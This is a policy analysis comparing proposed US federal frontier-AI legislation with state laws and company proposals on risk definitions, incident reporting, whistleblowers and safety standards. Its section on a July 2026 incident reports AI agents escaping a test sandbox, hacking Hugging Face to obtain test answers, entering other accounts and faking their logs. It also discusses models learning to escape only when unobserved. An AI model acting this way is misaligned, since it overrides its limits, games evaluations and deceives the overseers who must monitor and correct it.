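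Revenue tests also affect open-weight developers unevenly. The FRONTIER Act counts gross revenue from any business, so Meta would qualify on its advertising income even if it gave every model away, while a specialist laboratory that published its weights and earned little would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's proposal counts only AI revenue, but its alternative test of research spending would cover the largest of these specialist laboratories.

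The bill covers foreign developers through the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", which in American constitutional law includes trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that sells access to American customers would probably fall under it. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a Chinese company that only posts weights on a public website. The bill counts AI spending toward the higher tiers only if the company spent the money in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese laboratory that pays its staff and data centers at home could argue that most of its budget does not count.

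Enforcement would be harder still, since the government cannot easily inspect or fine a company with no office or assets in the country. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026) that "the genie is out of the bottle", because so many open models are already available and many come from overseas. In practice, a federal law would bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. This matters less while American companies build the most capable models, because new dangers then tend to appear first in models the law can reach.

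### What counts as a catastrophic risk

To qualify under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: provide help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

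The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across separate attacks. If 300 criminals each used a model for an attack that caused $5 million in damage, none of the attacks would count, even though the total damage would be $1.5 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft did not have this limit. The sponsors restored it from the state laws in July. The bill also does not define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether the term would include an agent that a person guides step by step through a break-in. The list of harms does not include AI that speeds up AI research, although Anthropic and OpenAI both put it among their main risks. The bill would cover it only if it led to one of the listed harms.

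The bill makes several exclusions, and the most contested is likely to be the one for information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. The exclusion also applies only to information. A novice trying to make a pathogen may need help diagnosing a failed experiment more than another textbook, and such help is rarely available in similar form elsewhere.

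Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, which would include most military uses. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded if the model did not contribute materially, though the main definition already requires a material contribution. Property does not include the value of shares, so a cyberattack that destroyed $100 million of equipment and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would fall far short of the threshold.

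Anthropic recommends a definition in line with California's and prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. Chemical and nuclear weapons are not among its priorities. OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk", even though its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

### The harms left out

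None of these plans treats fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy or unemployment as a frontier risk in itself. Ordinary fraud would not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition, but the theft of more than $1 billion by deception in one incident would if a model did it without human oversight.

There are good reasons for a narrow law. A lender that uses AI to reject applicants unfairly is already subject to civil-rights law, and a court can order it to pay compensation. Nobody can compensate the victims of an AI-enabled epidemic in the same way, and the developer is usually best placed to test for that danger before release. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that, in principle, an agency's job is easier when it has fewer kinds of risk to evaluate. Wider rules also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment argues that regulating the uses of AI can be more onerous than regulating models,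 partly because compliance costs deter customers.

The institute also thinks OpenAI's version is convenient for developers. Privacy, discrimination and consumer harms are the problems that impose continuing costs on a company selling AI products, and the blueprint does not say who would deal with these problems. A short list may also be hard to administer, since there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

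Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said in a story carried by ArcaMax that state laws did "far more for Americans" on child safety and consumer protection. The draft's one measure on jobs would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate the share of job losses due to AI. The July bill has no such measure.

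Steinhauser objected to a narrow federal law that also displaced state laws. If state laws stay in place, leaving these harms out of the federal law matters much less, because states and existing agencies can still act on them. The FRONTIER Act largely meets this condition, since it expressly preserves state consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws that govern how businesses use AI.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

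While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off, agents escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the escape to about July 9 and the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, and OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19. OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also entered a few accounts on other services.

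The attack was not a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it, because it injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The conduct does fit the definition in two ways, since it was a cyberattack without human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. It is harder to say whether the models posed a catastrophic *risk*, because a risk can exist before any harm occurs. Models that break into one company unprompted might do the same to a hospital network or a power company. The incident is evidence of such a risk, but a regulator would still have to show that harm on the required scale was foreseeable.

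The FRONTIER Act treats critical safety incidents as a separate category, with four triggers. Two do not apply, since OpenAI's account does not mention any theft of or tampering with model weights, and no catastrophic risk had materialized. The third is "loss of control" of a frontier model, which requires no injury or damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that any escape from a test environment would qualify. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might reply that it could have shut the agents down at any time. But OpenAI did not know for more than a week that its agents were outside their environment, which makes it hard to say that it was in control of them.

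Two other parts of the bill support this reading. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the sponsors clearly had unreleased models in mind. The section on state law refers to loss of control "over a deployed model", but the federal definition has no such limit. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report if the models had passed 10^26 operations.

The fourth trigger is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's evaluation does not rule out this trigger, because it was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI. The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to prove.

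Under the state laws, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it fell into the deception category. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and their other three categories all require actual harm, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found each element of the deception category uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 10, a California official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That considerably strengthens the case for deception, but it does not settle whether catastrophic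 risk had increased.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason why the state law did not apply, which is that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. But the exclusion is narrower than that and applies only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

Anthropic's June plan would probably have had the same result as the state laws, because it counts loss of control only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Its deception trigger is almost the same as theirs. A federal law that copied the plan or the state laws would leave the government dependent on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

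Officials might have learned little even from a mandatory report. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary chooses to require more by regulation. From those three facts, officials could not have learned how hard the escape had been, which safeguards were off, or whether OpenAI had seen warning signs. The warning signs matter because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The bill also would not require a developer to notify a company attacked by its models. Reports would be due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident occurred, so a report based on the July discovery would have been due at about the time OpenAI went public anyway. Evidence from May might have made a report due much earlier.

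Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. These would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capability, and security failures, even without proof of deception or loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would easily qualify, but so would many lesser events, so they recommend light reports, longer deadlines for less urgent cases, and rules that an agency can adjust.

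Frequent reports could also give developers a bad incentive. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a company under pressure to reduce escapes might train its models to stop trying to escape, or might inadvertently train them to try only when nobody is watching. Either way, the government would receive fewer reports and would need other evidence, such as an outside evaluator's tests, to know which had happened.

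## What would developers have to do?

Most of the duties in the federal plans are already law somewhere else. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found four obligations in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks of the developer's models and taking steps to reduce those risks. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet them. Many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups worked on the European and American rules at about the same time, so CSIS doubts that Europe simply exported its rules to America.

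The plans differ mainly in detail and timing, which are easiest to see by following one model. Suppose a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier starts training a model in January, lets its employees use it from May, offers a preview to selected partners in September and opens it to the public in October. Most of the Act's duties begin a year after enactment, so suppose also that it became law well over a year earlier.

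### Before and during training

A large developer would first have to register. The House text of the FRONTIER Act bars it from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. New York and Illinois require similar filings, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft did not. The requirement is registration rather than licensing, because the Under Secretary would have no stated power to reject a complete statement.

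By then the company would also have published a safety framework. It must explain how the company decides whether a capability is dangerous, tests its models for such capabilities, involves outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how test results affect the decision to release a model or use it in-house. The company must follow the framework, review it at least once a year and publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days.

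Most of this list comes from SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California's list also includes applying mitigations (measures that reduce a risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens) and managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The federal bill's drafters probably left out mitigations by mistake, because the bill still defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Leaving out internal use could matter more, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had got around OpenAI's oversight.

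The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add minimum requirements. Under SB 53, a company that honestly describes a weak testing process and then follows it has largely complied with the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations on what every framework must contain, and would review them every year. The regulations could, for example, specify which tests a company must describe before it lets employees use a new model.

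Anthropic's plan would make testing a separate requirement. Developers would test for each of the plan's four risk categories, publish a summary of the results, name the corporate officer responsible for the safety framework and certify every year that they had followed it. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold. Neither Anthropic's plan nor the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to tell the government that it had started a training run.

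Developers need to protect the weights from theft throughout training. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 each cover this in one item of the safety framework and let the company choose the measures. Anthropic proposes a full security program that also covers training systems and partners' access, and guards against employees as well as outsiders. Developers would regularly attack their own defenses and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. CSIS was surprised that an earlier Anthropic proposal contained no security measures.

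### When employees start using the model

In May the company starts using the model internally, perhaps without some of the safeguards the model will have at release. Its safety framework determines which tests the company must run beforehand. Once internal use begins, the FRONTIER Act would require the company to submit, at least every three months, a confidential summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use.

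California and New York have similar rules, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's wording. Both states ask for a summary of "any assessment", which arguably requires nothing of a company that has not made one, whereas the federal bill refers to "an assessment", which implies that one must exist. A California developer can also change its reporting schedule by informing the state, but under the federal bill the Under Secretary would have to agree to the change.

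Even with quarterly reports, the Commerce Department could learn about risks late. If the company sent its last summary on April 30, the next would not be due until the end of July. Employees could use the model to help build its successor for nearly three months before the department learned anything about the risks.

Anthropic would instead require developers to publish a risk report every six months. The report would explain how people could misuse the developer's models, how the models could go wrong, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains. A reader should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" to that of someone with all of the developer's information, which is a demanding standard. The report would cover an internal model only if it was substantially riskier than those the developer already offers customers. Anthropic accepts that reports may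 need to be more frequent if AI progress accelerates.

The FRONTIER Act would not create a separate duty to monitor models during training and testing, although outside assessors would judge how the very largest developers monitor risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to add such a duty to SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models for behavior such as breaking into computer systems, and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

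OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards may also be necessary. His first point is weaker if the monitoring duty applies only to large developers, as most of SB 53 does. That duty would address the July attack much more directly than rules to protect model weights from theft, because nobody had stolen a model.

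### At release

The September preview would count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act because the partners are third parties using the model. The developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time the preview began. The report would cover the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outsiders took part. A later change that called for a new risk assessment, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, would require another report.

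As an exception, if the partners have agreed to confidentiality for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until the wider release. This suits a model with strong hacking abilities, since a company might want to let defenders use it before describing those abilities publicly. In the example, the government would receive the report in September and the public in October.

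Anthropic's equivalent is a system card, a document on a model's capabilities, limits and test results. The duty would begin at general release, not during a limited preview. It would apply only if the model was materially more capable than the company's earlier models in one of the four risk categories, or had materially weaker safeguards.

SB 53 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act about false statements. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only certain required documents, chiefly the transparency report, so it would not apply to a misleading blog post or interview. Lying to the government is already a federal crime, but that prohibition does not cover what a company tells the public.

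### When something goes wrong

Suppose that in November, during a test of an updated version, agents escape onto the internet but hurt nobody. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. Under Anthropic's plan and the three state laws, it would probably not have to report the escape, as with the July attack.

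If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Because the bill makes this an exception to the 72-hour rule, a literal reading could mean that the Commerce Department never receives a report on the most urgent cases. The sponsors probably want both reports, and could add a few words to say so.

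The bill's short list of facts for a report also leaves out "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, which California and New York require.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to CSIS, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These tiers cover many events that no American plan would, but a developer has longer to report a death under the Code than it would under the FRONTIER Act.

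The number of reports would depend heavily on the definition of a critical incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Few of these incidents would probably require a report under the state laws, but most might under the FRONTIER Act. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a website it should not have, but others may have been early warnings of the July attack.

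Congress faced a similar problem with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left much of the definition of "substantial" to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the duty does not apply until the agency issues a final rule. CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Many companies objected that it was too broad, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

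The FRONTIER Act avoids that delay by defining a critical safety incident in the statute, but it leaves "loss of control" undefined and would give the Under Secretary no express power to clarify the term. CIRCIA offers a useful model for handling tests because it excludes a simulated attack only when the owner of the affected system asked for it. A frontier law with the same rule could exempt developers from reporting attacks on their own test systems while still requiring them to report an attack on another company.

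CIRCIA also exempts its reports from public-records requests, as SB 53 does. The FRONTIER Act exempts outside assessments but not incident reports. Companies might still rely on the general exemption for confidential business information, but they would probably report incidents more candidly if the bill explicitly exempted those reports.

### Employees who raise concerns

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no whistleblower protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have banned retaliation against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. Under the July bill, an employee could report an incident confidentially through the public reporting channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that person.

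SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

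Illinois also has confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislators dropped theirs, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protections are effective and cost little. Anthropic proposes protecting contractors as well as employees and banning contracts that prevent them from reporting. The lack of whistleblower protections is the easiest gap in the FRONTIER Act to fill. It is also one of the more important, because the other duties rely on the company to report what it knows.

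| Law or plan | Incident report | If death or serious injury is imminent | Regular risk reports | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | Every 3 months on internal use; confidential | None |
| Anthropic's plan | 15 days | No separate deadline | Every 6 months; public | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No deadline | No deadline | No schedule | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | 24 hours | Every 3 months on internal use; confidential | Yes |
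| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Every 3 months on internal use | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Risk assessments sent to the state | Yes |

The Future of Privacy Forum gives the Illinois deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version where California and New York differed, so the shorter period is more likely.

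### Who decides what the public can read

In each of these laws and plans, the developer makes the first decision about what to remove from a public document. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. DLA Piper points out that Illinois officials receive only the redacted version of the annual audit and have no explicit right to the original.

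The FRONTIER Act gives the federal government more access but may give the public less. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary a full copy. But for safety frameworks and transparency reports, the bill drops the word "necessary" and adds a new ground for redaction, the company's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework largely describes such mechanisms. A company could publish its test results but redact its safeguards, leaving readers unable to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

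The bill has stricter rules for redacting the outside assessments of very large developers. Redactions must be reasonably necessary, and the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review them. The sponsors could extend this procedure to every public document under the Act. Anthropic would instead have an independent evaluator read the full risk report and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. This would help readers decide how far to trust the report without revealing secrets.

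### The record so far

Of the three laws, only California's is in force, so there is little experience to draw on. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the state's safety framework duty in 2028 as well.

An early dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Such disputes are hard to settle when the law requires a company to follow a document it wrote itself. If the wording is vague, the company has a plausible defense, and it can make the wording vaguer next time as long as it publishes a justification.

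Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential. The state's emergency services office is to publish anonymized totals each year from January 1, 2027. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other companies may have had no such failures, or no duty to disclose them.

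The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI over the July attack lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet ruled on these claims, and OpenAI had earlier said that it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. If the allegations are true, the state struggled to get detailed records even with subpoenas, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to hand over full copies routinely.

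The European record is also short. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Most leading American developers signed the Code of Practice, but Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act.

There is more evidence about voluntary commitments, and much of it is unfavorable. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. In 2025 the institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments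 that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both graders campaign for stronger safety measures, and their grades involve judgment, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's promises.

The companies mainly cite competition in their defense. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, arguing that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so. These concerns are reasonable for a single company, but they are also an argument for a law that binds all of its American competitors.

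Companies do sometimes keep burdensome commitments. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security controls. This was a month after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny.

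## How safe would a model have to be?

A developer could test its model, publish the results and report every incident on time, and still release a model that might help someone kill thousands of people. California, New York and Illinois require each developer to follow its own safety framework, but don't say how safe a model must be. The FRONTIER Act defines an acceptable level of safety, but may not require anyone to meet it.

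### Following a plan

Suppose a company's framework commits it to asking each new model 50 questions about pathogens and adding safeguards only if the model answers all 50 correctly. A model gets 48 right, and the company releases it without safeguards, as its framework allows. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would report each year on whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and this company would get a good report. The framework must identify risk thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might rule out such a weak test, but the bill doesn't specify how strict they must be.

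This kind of duty can also discourage ambitious promises. If a more careful rival pledged to hold back any model that answered 30 or more questions correctly, it would break the law by releasing one that answered 31.

A duty to follow a plan still has some advantages. Experts don't agree on the right tests, so a statute that specified them now could soon require the wrong ones. It is also easier for an auditor to check whether a company followed its plan than whether its model is safe.

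State legislators have tried to go further. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but the 2026 amendments removed it.

### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a nearly identical phrase from the June draft, which would have applied the standard to large developers. The July bill applies it only to very large developers.

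The obvious way to apply this is to multiply each outcome's probability by its size. For example, an invented model has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people and destroys $10 billion of property. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the total loss would be $23 billion. The expected loss is 10% of that, or $2.3 billion a year. If the model's benefits are worth $50 billion a year, it passes easily. The table compares this model with four other invented ones. The epidemic in the last two rows kills a million people.

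| Invented model | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Yearly benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model | 10% | $23 billion | $2.3 billion | $50 billion | Passes |
| Same risk, few customers | 10% | $23 billion | $2.3 billion | $2 billion | Fails |
| Certain catastrophe | 100% | $23 billion | $23 billion | $50 billion | Passes |
| Epidemic, low estimate | 0.1% | $13 trillion | $13 billion | $50 billion | Passes |
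| Epidemic, high estimate | 1% | $13 trillion | $130 billion | $50 billion | Fails |

On this arithmetic, a model that was certain to kill 1,000 people every year would pass if it was valuable enough. The bill requires only that probability and magnitude be considered, so an assessor who thought mass deaths especially bad could avoid that result by giving them extra weight. But another assessor might simply multiply probability by magnitude, and the bill would allow it.

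A developer can also pass the test without taking cheap precautions. Suppose a $100 million filter would halve the popular model's risk, preventing $1.15 billion of expected losses a year. The standard doesn't require the filter, because the model passes without it.

The bill also weighs benefits and harms unequally. It adds up small benefits, such as conveniences, but counts harm only from a single catastrophic incident, so thousands of small thefts would not count against a model. It also judges each model separately. Ten models that each had an independent 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe could all pass, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

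The bill doesn't say whose benefits count, either. Customers pay for the value they get from the model, so a developer that added its revenue to that value would count some of the benefit twice.

Adding up benefits and losses also hides who gains and who loses. A patient who takes a medicine gets most of its benefit and bears most of its risk, and can refuse it. An AI model's benefits go mainly to its developer and users, but an epidemic would also kill people who had never used the model, many of them abroad. No company could pay for a $13 trillion loss, so even a developer that expected to be sued would have too little financial reason to prevent one.

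Still, legislators have good reason to consider benefits. A strict limit based only on risk might block a model that could help design vaccines or repair software flaws before criminals found them. The FRONTIER Act sets no ceiling on risk that applies regardless of benefit, but Congress could add one and keep the benefit test.

### Whether anyone would have to meet it

Under section 5 of the bill, the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses each very large developer would recommend any corrections needed to reach the standard. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether those actions were adequate. The developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

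Suppose the developer agrees to make half the corrections and the IVO replies that half is not enough. The developer forwards the IVO's opinion, publishes the assessment with permitted redactions and keeps selling the model. It appears to have complied with section 5. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, omitting a required report or misleading the government in one. The listed violations do not include failing to reach the standard or refusing to make corrections.

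The rules for licensing IVOs support this reading. An IVO must lose its license if models it verified fail the standard, unless it recommended adequate corrections and the models failed because the developer did not make them. The drafters therefore foresaw that a developer might ignore its IVO, and they protected the IVO but set no penalty for the developer.

However, one sentence extends the "corrective action obligations under this section" to models that a company uses only internally, which implies that such obligations exist. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce the section, and might persuade a court that the sponsors can't have meant the assessments to be optional advice. The developer would reply that the section explicitly requires it only to describe its corrective action. The developer would have the stronger argument, at least on fines, because courts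 are reluctant to punish a company for breaking a duty that Congress did not clearly state.

The Under Secretary might fill the gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could mean that developers must make corrections. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for IVOs, and only IVOs hold licenses under the bill, so it may refer to correcting IVOs instead. If the Under Secretary applied it to developers, a court would not have to defer to that reading, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

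The power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks is more promising. The Under Secretary could require every framework to include a promise to make an IVO's corrections by a deadline. Section 4 already requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, so the promise would legally require them to reach the standard. But a company could challenge the rule in court, and a later Under Secretary could repeal it. The bill's emergency power would help only when a catastrophic risk was imminent.

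Congress could settle the matter by requiring very large developers to meet the standard and make the necessary corrections, and by listing failure to do either as a violation. Trahan promised the full text of the revised bill when she released the summary in November, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The new text will close the gap only if it includes those duties and a penalty for breaching them.

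### Other ways to set the standard

One option in Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act if a developer's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. This test doesn't count benefits, so the popular model in the table would presumably fail however much it earned. The framework also suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a more valuable model be more dangerous.

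But Anthropic does not define "significant". Under another of its suggestions, the agency would need a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator, and could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. In practice, the developer or evaluator would decide what "significant" meant. The test also covers models "as deployed", so it might not apply to a model still in training.

The Senate negotiators' duty of care focuses on the developer's conduct. American courts often decide whether a company took reasonable precautions by comparing a precaution's cost with the harm it would probably prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the injury's size. Omitting the $100 million filter would easily count as negligence under this formula, because the filter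 prevents $1.15 billion of expected losses. A duty of care would therefore require cheap precautions that developers may be able to skip under the FRONTIER Act's test.

If no affordable precaution would make a model much safer, a careful company might satisfy the duty and still release something very dangerous. The senators' proposed power to block unsafe models could deal with such cases, but Stan reported in September that they were still discussing how much power the government would have.

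The advocacy group ARI wants the government to have the final say on safety standards, with developers contributing only expertise. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring this, but ARI's claim holds for that bill too if section 5 creates no duty to reach the standard. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI considers the bill an improvement on the June draft.

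ARI's plan would give the decision to someone with no commercial interest in it. But "adequate" is no more precise than "significant" or "reasonable", and an agency would have to decide, with little guidance from Congress, how much risk the public should bear.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of nuclear reactors and aircraft have put numbers on acceptable risk. In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power. Under one of these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Americans' yearly risk from all other accidents was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

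The NRC also uses targets that engineers can calculate more easily. Each reactor should have no more than about one chance in 10,000 a year of serious damage to its core, and one in 100,000 of a large, early release of radiation. If all of the country's roughly 95 reactors just met the core-damage target, there would be about one such accident a century. These targets guide the NRC's rules and decisions, but a plant doesn't break the law just by missing one. They are the same for profitable and unprofitable reactors. The popular AI model's 10% yearly chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times the target for a large, early release.

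The Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure of an aircraft's systems that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gave one in a billion for each. The agency also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

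Congress could not simply copy aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours for AI. For one copy of a model running all year, that limit would allow one catastrophe in about 114,000 years. But a developer can run a million copies at once, and together they would be allowed almost nine catastrophes a year. A limit for AI would have to cover all the copies of a model together, and preferably the whole industry.

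### Whether AI risk can be measured

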